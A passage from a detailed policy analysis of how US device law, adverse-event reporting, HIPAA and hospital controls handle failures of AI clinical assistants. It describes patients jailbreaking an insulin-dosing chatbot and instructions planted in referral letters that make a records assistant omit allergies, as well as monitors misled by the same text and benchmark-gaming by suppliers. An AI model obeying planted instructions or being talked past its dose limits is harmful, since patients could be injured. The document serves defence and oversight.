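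These plans assume that the manufacturer tests a change before it reaches patients. If a supplier hosts the model and updates it without notice, patients will be using the new version before the manufacturer has tested it. A manufacturer that wants a plan for model updates therefore needs its supplier to keep the old version running until the new one passes the manufacturer's tests.

### Enforcement

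The FDA has the most influence before a device reaches the market. Morgan Lewis notes that the agency can refuse to clear a device because of its cybersecurity alone. The FDA's premarket guidance gives the example of alarm software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption to withstand a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer cannot show that the alarms remain accurate, the agency would probably find that the software is not equivalent to the older product it is compared with. The FDA could apply the same reasoning to an insulin assistant that patients can easily jailbreak, when the older product cannot be manipulated through conversation.

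After clearance, a manufacturer that fails to maintain the processes required by section 524B commits a prohibited act, and the government can seek a court order or prosecute. The FDA also warned in 2016 that a device may violate federal law if it has an uncontrolled risk that has not been remedied. These powers apply to the manufacturer's conduct, and a successful jailbreak does not by itself prove that the manufacturer broke the law, because the statute requires reasonable assurance of security and the FDA accepts that no device is completely secure.

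The FDA could act against poor security even before section 524B. In April 2017 it cited the quality rules in a warning letter to Abbott about the former St. Jude business. It found, among other things, that the company had not properly incorporated an outside firm's security findings into its own risk assessments. A manufacturer that commissions an attack test of its chatbot but leaves the findings out of its risk assessment would be open to the same criticism.

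Manufacturers can also face liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, so employees who know about an ignored weakness have a strong incentive to report it.

In July 2025, the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle such a case without admitting liability. A former employee alleged that the company had sold systems with security weaknesses to federal agencies while stating that it met the required standards. The Justice Department maintained that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the systems. According to Morgan Lewis, the case relied on the FDA's older quality rules and did not cite the new cybersecurity requirements. The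 firm expects section 524B to make future cases easier to bring, because manufacturers now make explicit statements to the government about their security.

In an earlier case that is closer to AI testing, eClinicalWorks, an electronic health records vendor, paid $155 million in 2017 to settle allegations that it had obtained certification for its software dishonestly. The Justice Department said the company had programmed in only the drug codes it needed to pass the test, although the software was supposed to handle standard drug codes in general. A supplier that trained a model to refuse the attacks in a published benchmark would take a similar risk, as would a manufacturer that knowingly presented the score as proof of general resistance.

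The Act can apply whether or not a product is a medical device. The vendor of the records assistant has no patching duties under section 524B, but it might be liable if it told a veterans' hospital that planted instructions could not affect the assistant's summaries, knowing that they could. Telling the hospital how often the attacks succeeded in the vendor's tests would be safer.

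## Reporting patient harm from a safeguard failure

Manufacturers can disclose and patch a weakness before it hurts anyone. Once a device may have harmed a patient, a separate regulation, 21 CFR Part 803, requires manufacturers and hospitals to report the event. Its core requirements date from 1995, long before patients could get around a device's limits by talking to it.

### Who must report, and how soon

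*Medical Device Reporting* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires reports from manufacturers, importers and "device user facilities". These facilities include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics, but not doctors' offices. Individual doctors and patients may report if they wish.

| Who | Event | Report to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or certain malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
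| Manufacturer | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has asked about in writing | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Hospitals must also send the FDA a yearly summary of their reports. They do not have to report malfunctions that cause no death or serious injury, but in *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* the FDA invites them to do so through MedWatch, its voluntary reporting programme.

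The manufacturer's 30 days start when any of its employees learns of the event, for example when a patient tells a customer service agent that the insulin assistant put her in hospital. The five-day deadline would probably apply if the manufacturer had to switch off dose advice for everyone because patients were overdosing.

A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A patient who loses consciousness from low blood sugar has probably had one, even if she recovers fully, but a patient who just feels shaky and drinks some juice has not.

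The standard of proof is low. A manufacturer must report if the information "reasonably suggests" that its device may have been a factor. Reporting is not an admission of fault. The manufacturer need not report if a qualified person, such as a doctor or a biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that the device played no part, but it must keep the reasoning on file.

### When a malfunction is reportable

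A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include every claim in the labelling. The manufacturer must report a malfunction if a repeat of it would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to play a part in such harm.

The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) explains how to apply this test. The manufacturer should presume that the malfunction will happen again, and should report it if the chance of death or serious injury would then be more than remote. Once a malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, the manufacturer generally has to report every recurrence. Covington (2016) notes that the FDA restored a two-year limit on this presumption, so a manufacturer can stop reporting recurrences if two years pass without another death or serious injury.

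Defining a malfunction as a failure to meet specification works well for a device with a fixed specification. A pump that delivers six units when set to two has malfunctioned. But no manufacturer can truthfully specify that a foundation model will never output a forbidden dose. If the specification is that the model refuses 99.9% of requests for one, one failure in a thousand is arguably within specification.

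*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with diagnostic software. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and she turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell from her case alone whether the device malfunctioned. It might be clear from 100 patients, but the reporting system takes events one at a time.

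The labelling can determine whether a chatbot's failure counts as a malfunction. If the manufacturer promises on the label that the assistant will keep to the clinician's maximum dose, even one higher dose is a malfunction. Unfortunately, this rewards vague labels, because a manufacturer that promises less has fewer malfunctions to report.

### Four events under the rules

| Event | Must the manufacturer report it? | Must a hospital report it? |
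|---|---|---|
| A researcher bypasses the dosing device's safeguards, with no patient involved | Unclear | No |
| A pharmacist catches a wrong dose from the dosing device | Yes, if a repeat could seriously injure someone | No |
| A patient talks the dosing device out of its limits and is seriously injured | Yes | Yes, to the manufacturer |
| The records assistant omits an allergy and a patient is seriously injured | No | No |

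Suppose the researcher gets the assistant to give a dose of 60 units for a test patient whose maximum is 30. The manufacturer has to evaluate the complaint, because Part 803 covers information from any source. But if no one was injured, it has to report the event only if the bypass revealed a reportable malfunction. The manufacturer could argue that the device works as intended for its labelled use, which does not include deliberate attempts to trick it. FDA guidance gives this argument some support, since it does not require a report when user error is the sole cause and there has been no death or serious injury.

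That argument is weak if the device is labeled as staying within the clinician's limit. The researcher also made no error, because the bypass was deliberate. The most sensible reading is that the manufacturer should report the bypass if the model sets the dose. If a separate calculator would have kept the 60 units from reaching the patient, the chance of serious injury may be too remote to require a report.

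Read literally, the rule could also cover the manufacturer's own attack tests. A nightly test in which two of 200 prompts succeed would produce 730 failures a year, and the FDA would not benefit from a separate report on each one. One report for each distinct weakness, with a count of failures, would be more useful. The FDA already lets some manufacturers send quarterly summaries of malfunctions.

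The second event involves no attack. The assistant tells a patient to inject 60 units, she mentions it while collecting her insulin, and the pharmacist stops her. This is the clearest malfunction of the four. The pharmacist's intervention does not excuse the manufacturer from reporting, because the test is what would happen if the malfunction recurred and nobody caught it. But neither the pharmacist nor the patient's clinic has a duty to tell the manufacturer. Under Part 803, a manufacturer therefore depends on people volunteering information about near misses that could help it prevent an injury.

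In the third event, the patient persuades the assistant to agree that she needs 60 units, ignores the 20 shown on the screen and loses consciousness after injecting 60. The manufacturer must report this whether or not the device malfunctioned, even if her persistence explains the injury. Part 803 counts injuries that result from user error or inadequate design, and the FDA points out that a device can contribute to an injury while working properly. As worded, the rule also seems to apply to a hospital that treats her in its emergency department, even if it had no part in choosing the app.

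The fourth patient nearly dies after the records assistant leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary and a doctor prescribes penicillin. Part 803 does not apply, however badly the patient is hurt, because the assistant is administrative software and not a medical device. The hospital can investigate and complain to the vendor, but neither the hospital nor the vendor has to tell the FDA.

If a hospital-run model is a device and the hospital is its manufacturer, the hospital would have the reporting duties of both a manufacturer and a user facility, and would have to report malfunctions as well as injuries. Part 803 exempts a licensed practitioner who makes devices solely for their own patients, but a large hospital probably could not rely on that exemption.

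### The FDA's new database

For years the FDA published device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which combines reports on drugs, vaccines, devices and other products it regulates. The FDA planned to replace MAUDE with AEMS in May. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), a consultant's guide from 4 June, treats the replacement as complete, but in July the FDA still described itself as "implementing" the new system.

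The move to AEMS does not change who must report or when, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). The firm expects AEMS to publish device reports in near real time and let the public search back to 1986, whereas MAUDE covered only the last decade. Faster publication could reveal a cluster of injuries sooner, such as several overdoses in the week after a model update, but only if people report them.

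### What existing reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues linked 823 FDA-cleared AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Most of the devices were diagnostic or monitoring tools with narrow tasks, so the study is evidence about the reporting system, not chatbots.

Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor (275), accounted for 63% of the reports. The researchers state that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98%, but their table does not support this, because the four most-reported product types had 776 reports, or 82%.

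A product may have many reports because it has more users or a more conscientious manufacturer, not because it is dangerous. A small number of reports can be misleading too. One system for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely had only two, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

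Much of the basic information was missing, and more often than for other devices.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Occupation of the person reporting | 30% | 12.7% |

About 91% of the reports described malfunctions and 9% injuries. Only two described deaths, and in both the caller had not indicated that the device was involved. In one report labelled as an injury, a patient received a false negative from HeartFlow's analysis of a heart scan and later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the error to an analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label for this event, but Part 803 covers injuries caused by user error, so the company had good reason to use it.

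Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked whether reports gave any sign of trouble with devices that manufacturers later recalled. They followed 903 AI devices until August 2024 and searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 826 of the devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled.

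About half of the recalls therefore involved devices with no matching report or notice. Manufacturers may recall a device after finding a fault in their own tests, so this does not prove that patients suffered unreported harm. The team also matched records by device and company names, and could have missed some matches. Still, a hospital should not treat the absence of reports as evidence that a device is safe.

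Among the recalled devices that had reports, the most common problem was how people used the device, which affected 12 of them. If the same holds for conversational devices, a manufacturer that dismisses jailbreaks as the patient's fault could miss an early warning.

Reporting is also poor for devices in general. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study that found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events. According to the study, the FDA had let some companies send in "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information.

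### Why harm from a chatbot could go unseen

A harmful reply can be as hard to reproduce as a reported jailbreak, because the model may answer differently each time. The supplier of a hosted model may also have updated it since the incident, so the version that harmed the patient may no longer exist for engineers to examine as they would a broken pump.

When a safeguard failure harms a patient, the clinician is likely to get the blame. If an AI records assistant leaves a penicillin allergy out of a patient's summary and a doctor then prescribes penicillin, the hospital will probably record a prescribing error on its incident form. Someone would have to compare the summary with the full chart to discover the omission. If an instruction planted in a referral letter caused it, they would have to find that instruction too.

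Sometimes nobody has a record of the conversation. The manufacturer may have deleted it for privacy, or the supplier may never have kept a log. Patients do not always cooperate. DarioHealth wrote in one report that a user "refused to troubleshoot", and in another that the user had not replied to several follow-up attempts. A patient who knows she talked the assistant into a dangerous answer may be especially reluctant to share the conversation.

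The current list of required information, in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what information must I submit*, includes the device's brand, its model or serial number and whether anyone returned it for examination. It has no separate entries for the most useful facts, which are the version of the AI model, the standing instructions, the filters in use and the conversation. Manufacturers can and should include these in the written description, but researchers cannot easily search free text across thousands of reports.

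Reporters also choose codes for the type of problem. A wrong insulin dose might go under "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", which had 156,996 entries from April to August 2026, according to openFDA, the agency's public data service. A jailbreak might go under "Computer Software Problem", which had 11,850. The code for cases where no suitable code exists had 15,295. None of the 40 most common codes mentions AI, so an analyst looking for safeguard failures would have to read the descriptions one by one. The FDA could fix much of this by adding a few codes and a field for the model version.

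### How few reports would arrive

Suppose an assistant has 50,000 conversations a month and gives one harmful reply in every 10,000. That makes 60 harmful replies a year. If people recognise and report one in twenty, the manufacturer receives three reports a year. The one-in-twenty figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real share for clinical chatbots.

No hospital would see a pattern either. If 25 hospitals shared the conversations equally, each would have one harmful reply every five months and report one about every eight years.

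If an update tripled the rate of harmful replies, there would be 60 over the next four months, and the manufacturer could expect three reports instead of one. It would have a 58% chance of receiving at least three, but even without the update, it would have an 8% chance of receiving that many in any four months. So even after 60 patients had received dangerous advice, a careful manufacturer might still be unsure whether anything had changed. The nightly attack test described earlier would probably detect a tripled failure rate within three nights, if its prompts covered the weakness.

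Reports are still useful because tests only cover failures that somebody anticipated. A single report that includes the conversation and the model version could reveal a new kind of failure, which the manufacturer can then add to its tests.

### Reporting outside the FDA

Hospitals can also report to patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse incidents from many health care providers, whether or not the product involved is a medical device. A 2005 federal law makes most of what hospitals send them confidential and keeps it out of most lawsuits, so staff can be more open about their mistakes. A patient safety organisation is therefore one of the few places where a hospital could report the missing allergy and find out whether others had seen the same thing.

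Patient safety organisations cannot make a vendor fix anything, and confidentiality limits what they can tell the public. Reporting to one does not replace a report that Part 803 requires. A hospital that uses the records assistant should send its incidents to one and tell the vendor separately.

Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news coverage. The OECD's entry on Utah's prescription pilot, *AI Prescription Refill Program Sparks Safety Concerns in Utah*, shows the weakness of this approach. An AI system wrote the summary and classified the pilot as an incident involving physical injury, but the entry describes only the worries of doctors and experts, and no injured patient. Utah's AI office had received no reports of serious safety incidents in the pilot's first months.

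A hospital can use such a database to learn about a controversy or a new type of failure. It is a poor basis for counting injuries because it can include events that harmed nobody and miss injuries that never made the news, such as an allergic reaction.

### More monitoring in exchange for more uncertainty

Manufacturers and regulators can also look for harm rather than wait for reports. Researchers have borrowed this idea from drug safety, where regulators study how a medicine performs in large numbers of patients after approval. The AI version is called algorithmovigilance, a name that *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* traces to a 2021 proposal by Embi. Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to update the FDA every quarter on changes to their training data and to the settings where people use their devices. They also suggest that manufacturers look for unstable behaviour,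 including by attacking their own devices, and report what they find.

Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA, in its August 2026 discussion paper, asked whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device's benefits and risks before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. The monitoring options include repeating the device's benchmark tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of its work and watching for declining performance. According to Hall Render, the FDA also asked about AI "supervisory agents" that would monitor the device, and recognised that these would need evaluation too.

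The trade is appealing because ruling out rare failures in advance takes a lot of testing. A manufacturer that finds no harmful replies in 3,000 realistic test conversations can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. At 50,000 conversations a month, that could still mean up to 50 harmful replies a month. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 test conversations with no harmful replies, and a clinician or a reliable automated judge would have to check each one.

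But monitoring can miss rare failures too. Suppose the assistant gives five harmful replies a month. If clinicians reviewed a random 1% of its conversations, they would read 500 a month and find a harmful reply about once every 20 months. An automated monitor could screen all 50,000. If it caught four of the five harmful replies and wrongly flagged 1% of the other conversations, clinicians would still review about 500 a month but would find four harmful replies. This is a much better use of their time, provided the text that misled the assistant does not also mislead the monitor.

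Before the discussion paper appeared, the American Hospital Association had suggested that detailed monitoring plans could help manufacturers get devices cleared more easily. It did so in comments on an earlier FDA request, reported by the trade magazine 24x7. It also wanted closer monitoring for riskier devices and better ways to report problems specific to AI, such as hallucinations. Innolitics had made a similar argument in 2024.

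The hospital association was concerned that small and rural hospitals may not have the staff or equipment to monitor AI tools. It asked the FDA to exempt administrative software and excluded decision support from any new requirements. This is understandable, but it would leave the records assistant unmonitored. Commenters on the August paper also disagreed about who should carry the burden of monitoring.

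Some evidence also supports keeping the premarket requirements strict. In Ren and colleagues' study, manufacturers recalled 2.6% of the devices that had a published clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. The difference was much less certain after the team adjusted for other device characteristics, so it does not prove that clinical studies prevent recalls. Bressman objects that Utah's pilots let companies start first and study the results later, and the same objection applies to this trade.

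The FDA should make the trade only where a failure is unlikely to do serious harm before monitoring detects it. The dosing device might qualify if its calculator takes readings directly from the meter and the app shows only approved text about doses. A version in which the model sets the dose should not qualify, because the first sign of a failure could be a patient's death.

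## What hospitals can do when safeguards may fail

Device law doesn't require anyone to monitor the records assistant, and even a closely monitored device can fail on a hospital's patients before its manufacturer notices. Hospitals therefore need their own protections.

### When a manufacturer may pass a risk to a hospital

The FDA considers device cybersecurity a responsibility that manufacturers share with hospitals, clinicians and patients. But it advises manufacturers to transfer a risk to users only after identifying and assessing all the relevant information about the risk and sharing it with them. Manufacturers should also consider whether those users can manage the risk, and should include the task of managing it in usability tests with typical users.

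A hospital can often meet these conditions for an ordinary device without understanding its software. If the manufacturer warns that an old monitor must stay off the internet, an engineer can unplug the cable and confirm that the monitor is offline. A warning that a foundation model "may be manipulated" gives the engineer no specific action to take. The manufacturer may not know when or how the model will fail, and the hospital cannot inspect the model. A manufacturer therefore cannot properly transfer the whole risk of a breakable model to a hospital.

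A vendor may be able to transfer a narrower risk to hospitals. Suppose it reports that its AI summaries left out a recorded allergy in 4 of 1,000 test charts, and asks hospitals to display the allergy list from the patient's record beside each summary. A hospital then knows what can go wrong and roughly how often, and can check that the list appears.

Asking doctors to "review each summary carefully" is different because they may miss what a summary leaves out. The vendor could test this by removing an allergy from each of 20 summaries and asking ward doctors to find the omissions. If they found only eight, the test would show that the vendor's users cannot manage the risk. The FDA's conditions do not apply to the records assistant because it is not a device, but a hospital can still use them to judge what any vendor asks of it.

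### What HIPAA requires

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, protects electronic patient information whether or not the software that handles it is a medical device. Hospitals must analyse the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of this information and reduce them to a reasonable level. They must also record activity in the systems that hold it, reassess their security when their operations change, and plan how to keep working in an emergency. Vendors that handle patient information for a hospital have similar duties.

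A HIPAA risk analysis of the records assistant would trace where patients' text goes, who can add to it and whether the model could reveal or change it. The rule is best suited to leaks, but it also covers unauthorised changes to information, so it would apply if a planted instruction made the assistant delete an allergy from the chart. It is less clear whether the rule applies when the chart stays intact and only the new summary is incomplete. If a nurse jailbreaks the hospital-run model into giving bad general advice about opioids, no patient information may be involved. A hospital that does only a HIPAA analysis could therefore miss the failures most likely to injure someone.

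The government proposed a major revision of the HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025. Under the current rule, hospitals can treat some measures as "addressable", which means they may use an alternative if they document a good reason. The revision would end this flexibility and require an inventory of technology, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. It would also require yearly penetration tests and set a 15-day limit for patching critical flaws.

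None of this is in force. The government has moved its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists the rule as a "long-term action" (McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, 2026). Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine suspect that only the less controversial parts will survive (*HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026). Vendors of electronic health records have objected that some requirements depend on "authoritative sources" that the proposal never names (EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"*, 2026).

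Hospitals should make an inventory of their AI tools without waiting for the rule. Many have discovered AI features that came with a device update or records-system upgrade and that nobody had assessed, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The council is a coalition of hospitals, device makers, insurers and other health organisations that advises the government.

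### Voluntary guidance for hospitals

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. They ask hospitals to set up AI governance, protect privacy, secure data, monitor quality, assess risk and bias, and train staff. They also encourage hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially, for example through patient safety organisations. Such reports would help hospitals learn of safeguard failures elsewhere. However, a hospital could follow all of the advice and still not know what to do about a planted instruction. They left the details to later playbooks and planned a voluntary certification.

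The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers more specific guidance, which is also voluntary. Its April 2026 guide covers buying AI from vendors, and its *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) covers running it safely.

In the buying guide, the council rates tools by the harm a failure could do. A tool has medium impact if people keep full control and review every output. It has high impact if it substantially influences important decisions, as automated dosing recommendations do. The records assistant appears to have medium impact because a clinician reads each summary. But that rating depends on the clinician catching the errors, and experiments give good reason to doubt that this will happen.

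### How well clinicians catch wrong output

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

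Explanations from the AI may not help clinicians much when its predictions are wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases. The clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and showing them which parts of an image the model had relied on made no reliable difference.

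Training doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. Those who received some wrong advice from a language model scored about 14 points lower than those who received only correct advice.

The closest study to the records assistant is *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of these faulty drafts unedited.

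These were simulations, and doctors may be more careful when a real patient could be hurt. But errors were far more common in the experiments than they should be in practice, and people tend to stop looking for a problem they rarely see. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the doctor has to notice that something is missing.

Checking everything would also take too long. If the assistant writes 200 summaries a day and comparing each with the chart takes four minutes, clinicians would spend more than 13 hours a day checking. Checking only allergies, blood thinners and doses might take 30 seconds per summary, or less than two hours a day. Limiting sign-off to these items is a better use of clinicians' time, provided the screen shows the original entries next to the summary.

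Clinician sign-off will stop absurd recommendations and some subtler ones, but the hospital should find out how many. It can plant a few errors in practice summaries and count how many its staff catch. One of Utah's tests for loosening the review of Nolla Health's prescriptions is how often clinicians agree with the system. That is weaker evidence, because clinicians who defer to the system also agree with it. Until a hospital has measured how many errors its staff catch, it should treat the records assistant as a high-impact tool and add controls that do not depend on a clinician noticing a mistake.

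### Limiting what the tool can do and read

The cheapest control is to give the tool as little authority as possible. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises that a system allowed to look up a patient's medications should not hold credentials that let it change orders. A person should approve every order, change to the medical record and message to a patient. By that standard, the records assistant should not file its own summaries in the chart.

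If a hospital does not give an AI assistant permission to order drugs or delete allergies from a chart, someone who manipulates the assistant cannot make it do either. Limiting its access to one chart at a time also prevents it from revealing another patient's records. These limits do not prevent it from writing a misleading summary. Hospitals should also check for indirect routes around the limits, since an AI system with few permissions might pass a request to another system that has more.

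Hospitals should also treat the text an AI tool reads as untrusted. The council lists clinical notes, intake forms, faxes, outside records and portal messages as places where someone could plant an instruction. For tools that listen to consultations, it adds spoken commands.

Hospitals can have the AI summarise outside documents separately from the hospital's own notes and show which document each statement came from. An instruction planted in a referral letter could then distort the summary of that letter but not the summary of the hospital's notes. The separation fails if a doctor copies the planted text into a note, because the text then appears to come from the hospital. It also does not protect against malicious insiders or honest mistakes.

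### Dose and allergy checks outside the model

Most hospitals have prescribing software that checks each new order against the patient's recorded allergies and standard dose limits. This check works the same way whether the doctor relied on the chart, a colleague or a manipulated AI summary. If the summary leaves out a recorded penicillin allergy and the doctor orders penicillin, the software should still raise an alert.

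The alert helps only if the doctor acts on it. In a study of hospital inpatients, Nanji and colleagues (2018) found that clinicians overrode about 73% of alerts for allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across the types of alert they studied, roughly 40% of overrides were inappropriate. A doctor who has just read a summary that mentions no allergy may be especially likely to dismiss an allergy alert as a mistake. The hospital could require a pharmacist's approval to override an alert for a severe allergy and leave minor alerts as they are.

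Ordinary software can also check only data entered in a form it can read, and it will miss a dose that is within the usual limits but wrong for the particular patient.

### Logs and tests after each model change

Logs help a hospital find the patients a failure may have affected, though they don't prevent failures. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to log what an AI system did, which data it used and who authorised the action. If an output informed a clinical decision, they should keep the log for as long as the medical record. They should also keep a copy of the instructions and settings for each version of the system and, if they run the model themselves, its parameters.

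Suppose an update on 3 March makes the assistant omit allergies from patient summaries, and a pharmacist notices on 10 March. At 200 summaries a day, the hospital has about 1,400 to review. It can start with patients who have a recorded allergy and received a new prescription that week. If the log does not identify the model version, the hospital will not know when the problem began and could have to review months of summaries.

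Testing the new version first might have prevented this. The council advises hospitals to use test cases that resemble their current patients, compare the results with the old version's, and stop the update if the new version does worse. For riskier tools, the new version can first run in "shadow mode", producing summaries that no one uses in care.

A small test can rule out only high error rates. If a hospital tries 60 charts with known allergies and the assistant omits none, the true omission rate could still be as high as about 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 charts without an omission. The hospital should also repeat a few of the tests every month, in case the model has changed without notice.

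### Switching the tool off

Hospitals need a way to stop every clinical AI tool and a plan for working without it. The council recommends estimating what would happen if the tool were unavailable for an hour, a day, three days and a week. Staff should practise the manual procedure at least once a year, because they may lose skills they no longer use. A hospital whose records assistant, triage tool and patient chatbot all use the same foundation model should practise working without all three at once.

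If a system carries out several steps by itself, switching it off halfway could leave a task unfinished. Staff therefore need to be able to interrupt it, hold its pending actions for review and keep a record of what it was doing.

The council wants more than one person to authorise high-impact uses of the off switch. For a summarising tool, this could leave a dangerous version running at night while a nurse looks for a second manager. It would be safer to let any shift supervisor turn the tool off but require two people, one of them a clinician, to turn it back on. Before they do, someone should find and fix the cause, repeat the tests and check whether affected patients need follow-up.

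An off switch can only limit harm after someone notices a problem. It works best when staff have an easy way to report a strange summary and know who will read the report.

### A planted instruction in the records assistant

Even together, these controls can leave a gap. Suppose an outside clinic faxes a referral letter that mentions a severe penicillin allergy the hospital has never recorded. Someone has planted an instruction in the letter that makes the assistant leave out allergies.

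The assistant has no authority to change the chart, so the chart stays as it was. The hospital displays its own allergy list beside the summary, but penicillin is not on the list, so the prescribing software raises no alert. The doctor sees that the summary matches the list and signs off. The patient could still receive penicillin even though every control has worked as designed.

The hospital can close most of this gap with an older routine, in which a nurse or pharmacist checks each incoming letter for allergies and enters them in the chart before the assistant summarises the letter. Ordinary software could help by flagging words such as "allergy" and "anaphylaxis". The routine takes staff time, but it also catches allergies that the assistant would have missed even without an attack.

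### Who repairs the hospital-run model

No vendor will send the hospital a notice or a patch for the model it runs itself. The council warns in its governance guide that patches for an open-source model may come late or never because no one "owns" it. Such models usually come without a warranty, so the hospital is fully responsible for security and testing. The council's buying guide excludes AI that hospitals develop internally, so a hospital that uses only that guide would overlook this model.

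The hospital needs to give the manufacturer's work to named people. One workable division is:

| Task | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for reports of new weaknesses | Security analyst | Weekly |
| Run attack tests and clinical tests | Model owner and a pharmacist | Monthly and before every change |
| Approve changes to the model, instructions or filters | One technical and one clinical manager | Before every change |
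| Repair the model or switch it off | Model owner, with a trained deputy | As soon as a serious failure appears |
| Decide whether to keep the model | The committee responsible for AI | At least yearly |

Besides the developer's announcements, the analyst can follow government alerts and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. These sources will rarely cover the hospital's fine-tuned version, so the hospital should test that version after every credible report about the original model.

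When the model fails a test, the owner will usually do better to restrict what it may answer than to retrain it. If staff can jailbreak it into giving opioid doses, for example, the hospital could block all dosing answers and send those questions to its drug reference. It could hire a specialist firm for harder repairs, but someone at the hospital still has to decide when the model is too dangerous to use.

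The hospital also needs to adjust its other controls, because when a nurse asks a general question, there may be no order for prescribing software to check and no second clinician may see the answer. The hospital could let the model quote only from the hospital's approved drug guide and show the relevant passage. It should also limit access to the model's files and record every change to the model's filters.

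A hospital that cannot name an owner and a deputy should not run its own model for clinical questions.

### What a contract should secure

With the records assistant, the hospital depends on what its vendor agrees to do. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests most of the following terms in its sample contract language.

| What to secure | Terms to ask for |
|---|---|
| Version notices | 30 days' notice of ordinary changes and 72 hours' notice of security patches, with release notes |
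| Control over updates | A test copy, the right to delay or reject an update, and help returning to the old version |
| Test results | The vendor's tests of each release, including attempts to plant instructions |
| Disclosure | The foundation models and subcontractors behind the tool, and any known safeguard failures |
| Log access | Inputs, outputs and model versions, in a form the hospital can search |
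| Incident cooperation | Notice within 24 to 48 hours, help with the investigation and a written account of the cause |
| Freedom to report | No limit on reporting safety events to regulators |

The vendor should be free to add emergency filters without the 72-hour wait, as long as it gives notice when it does. The right to reject an update does little for the hospital if the model supplier is about to withdraw the old version, so the hospital should ask how long the vendor can keep that version available.

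The council's two guides also differ on timing. In the governance guide, the council allows vendors up to 72 hours to report a compromised model and 30 days to report a change in the foundation model's provider. That wording could let a vendor switch providers and tell the hospital weeks later. The hospital should insist on advance notice so that it can test the new model before the switch.

Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* also recommends giving customers the right to approve significant algorithm changes and basing liability caps on clinical risk instead of standard software terms. Vendors may refuse, and the council reports that some offer one-sided contracts or will not sign the agreement that HIPAA requires when they handle patient information. Without that agreement, the hospital should not give the vendor any patient records. If the vendor refuses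 only to give notice of changes, the hospital might still buy the tool for low-risk work and test it more often.

### Costs and small hospitals

Small hospitals will struggle to do all of this. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to work with other agencies on training, technical help and possible funding, according to 24x7.

The council suggests that hospitals with fewer than 200 beds give AI oversight to an existing committee and make one person a part-time coordinator. A separate AI committee may become worthwhile once the hospital has about five AI systems, or even one high-risk system. Under that rule, a 25-bed hospital that adopted a single AI dosing tool might need one, which seems excessive. A pharmacist and a security contact who meet before each update would probably do more good.

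Small hospitals can also rely on the vendor's independent attack tests and add a few of their own. If five hospitals use the same version of the records assistant with the same settings, each could test 60 charts and share its results as counts, without any patient information. Together they would have the 300 charts needed to rule out an omission rate above about 1%.

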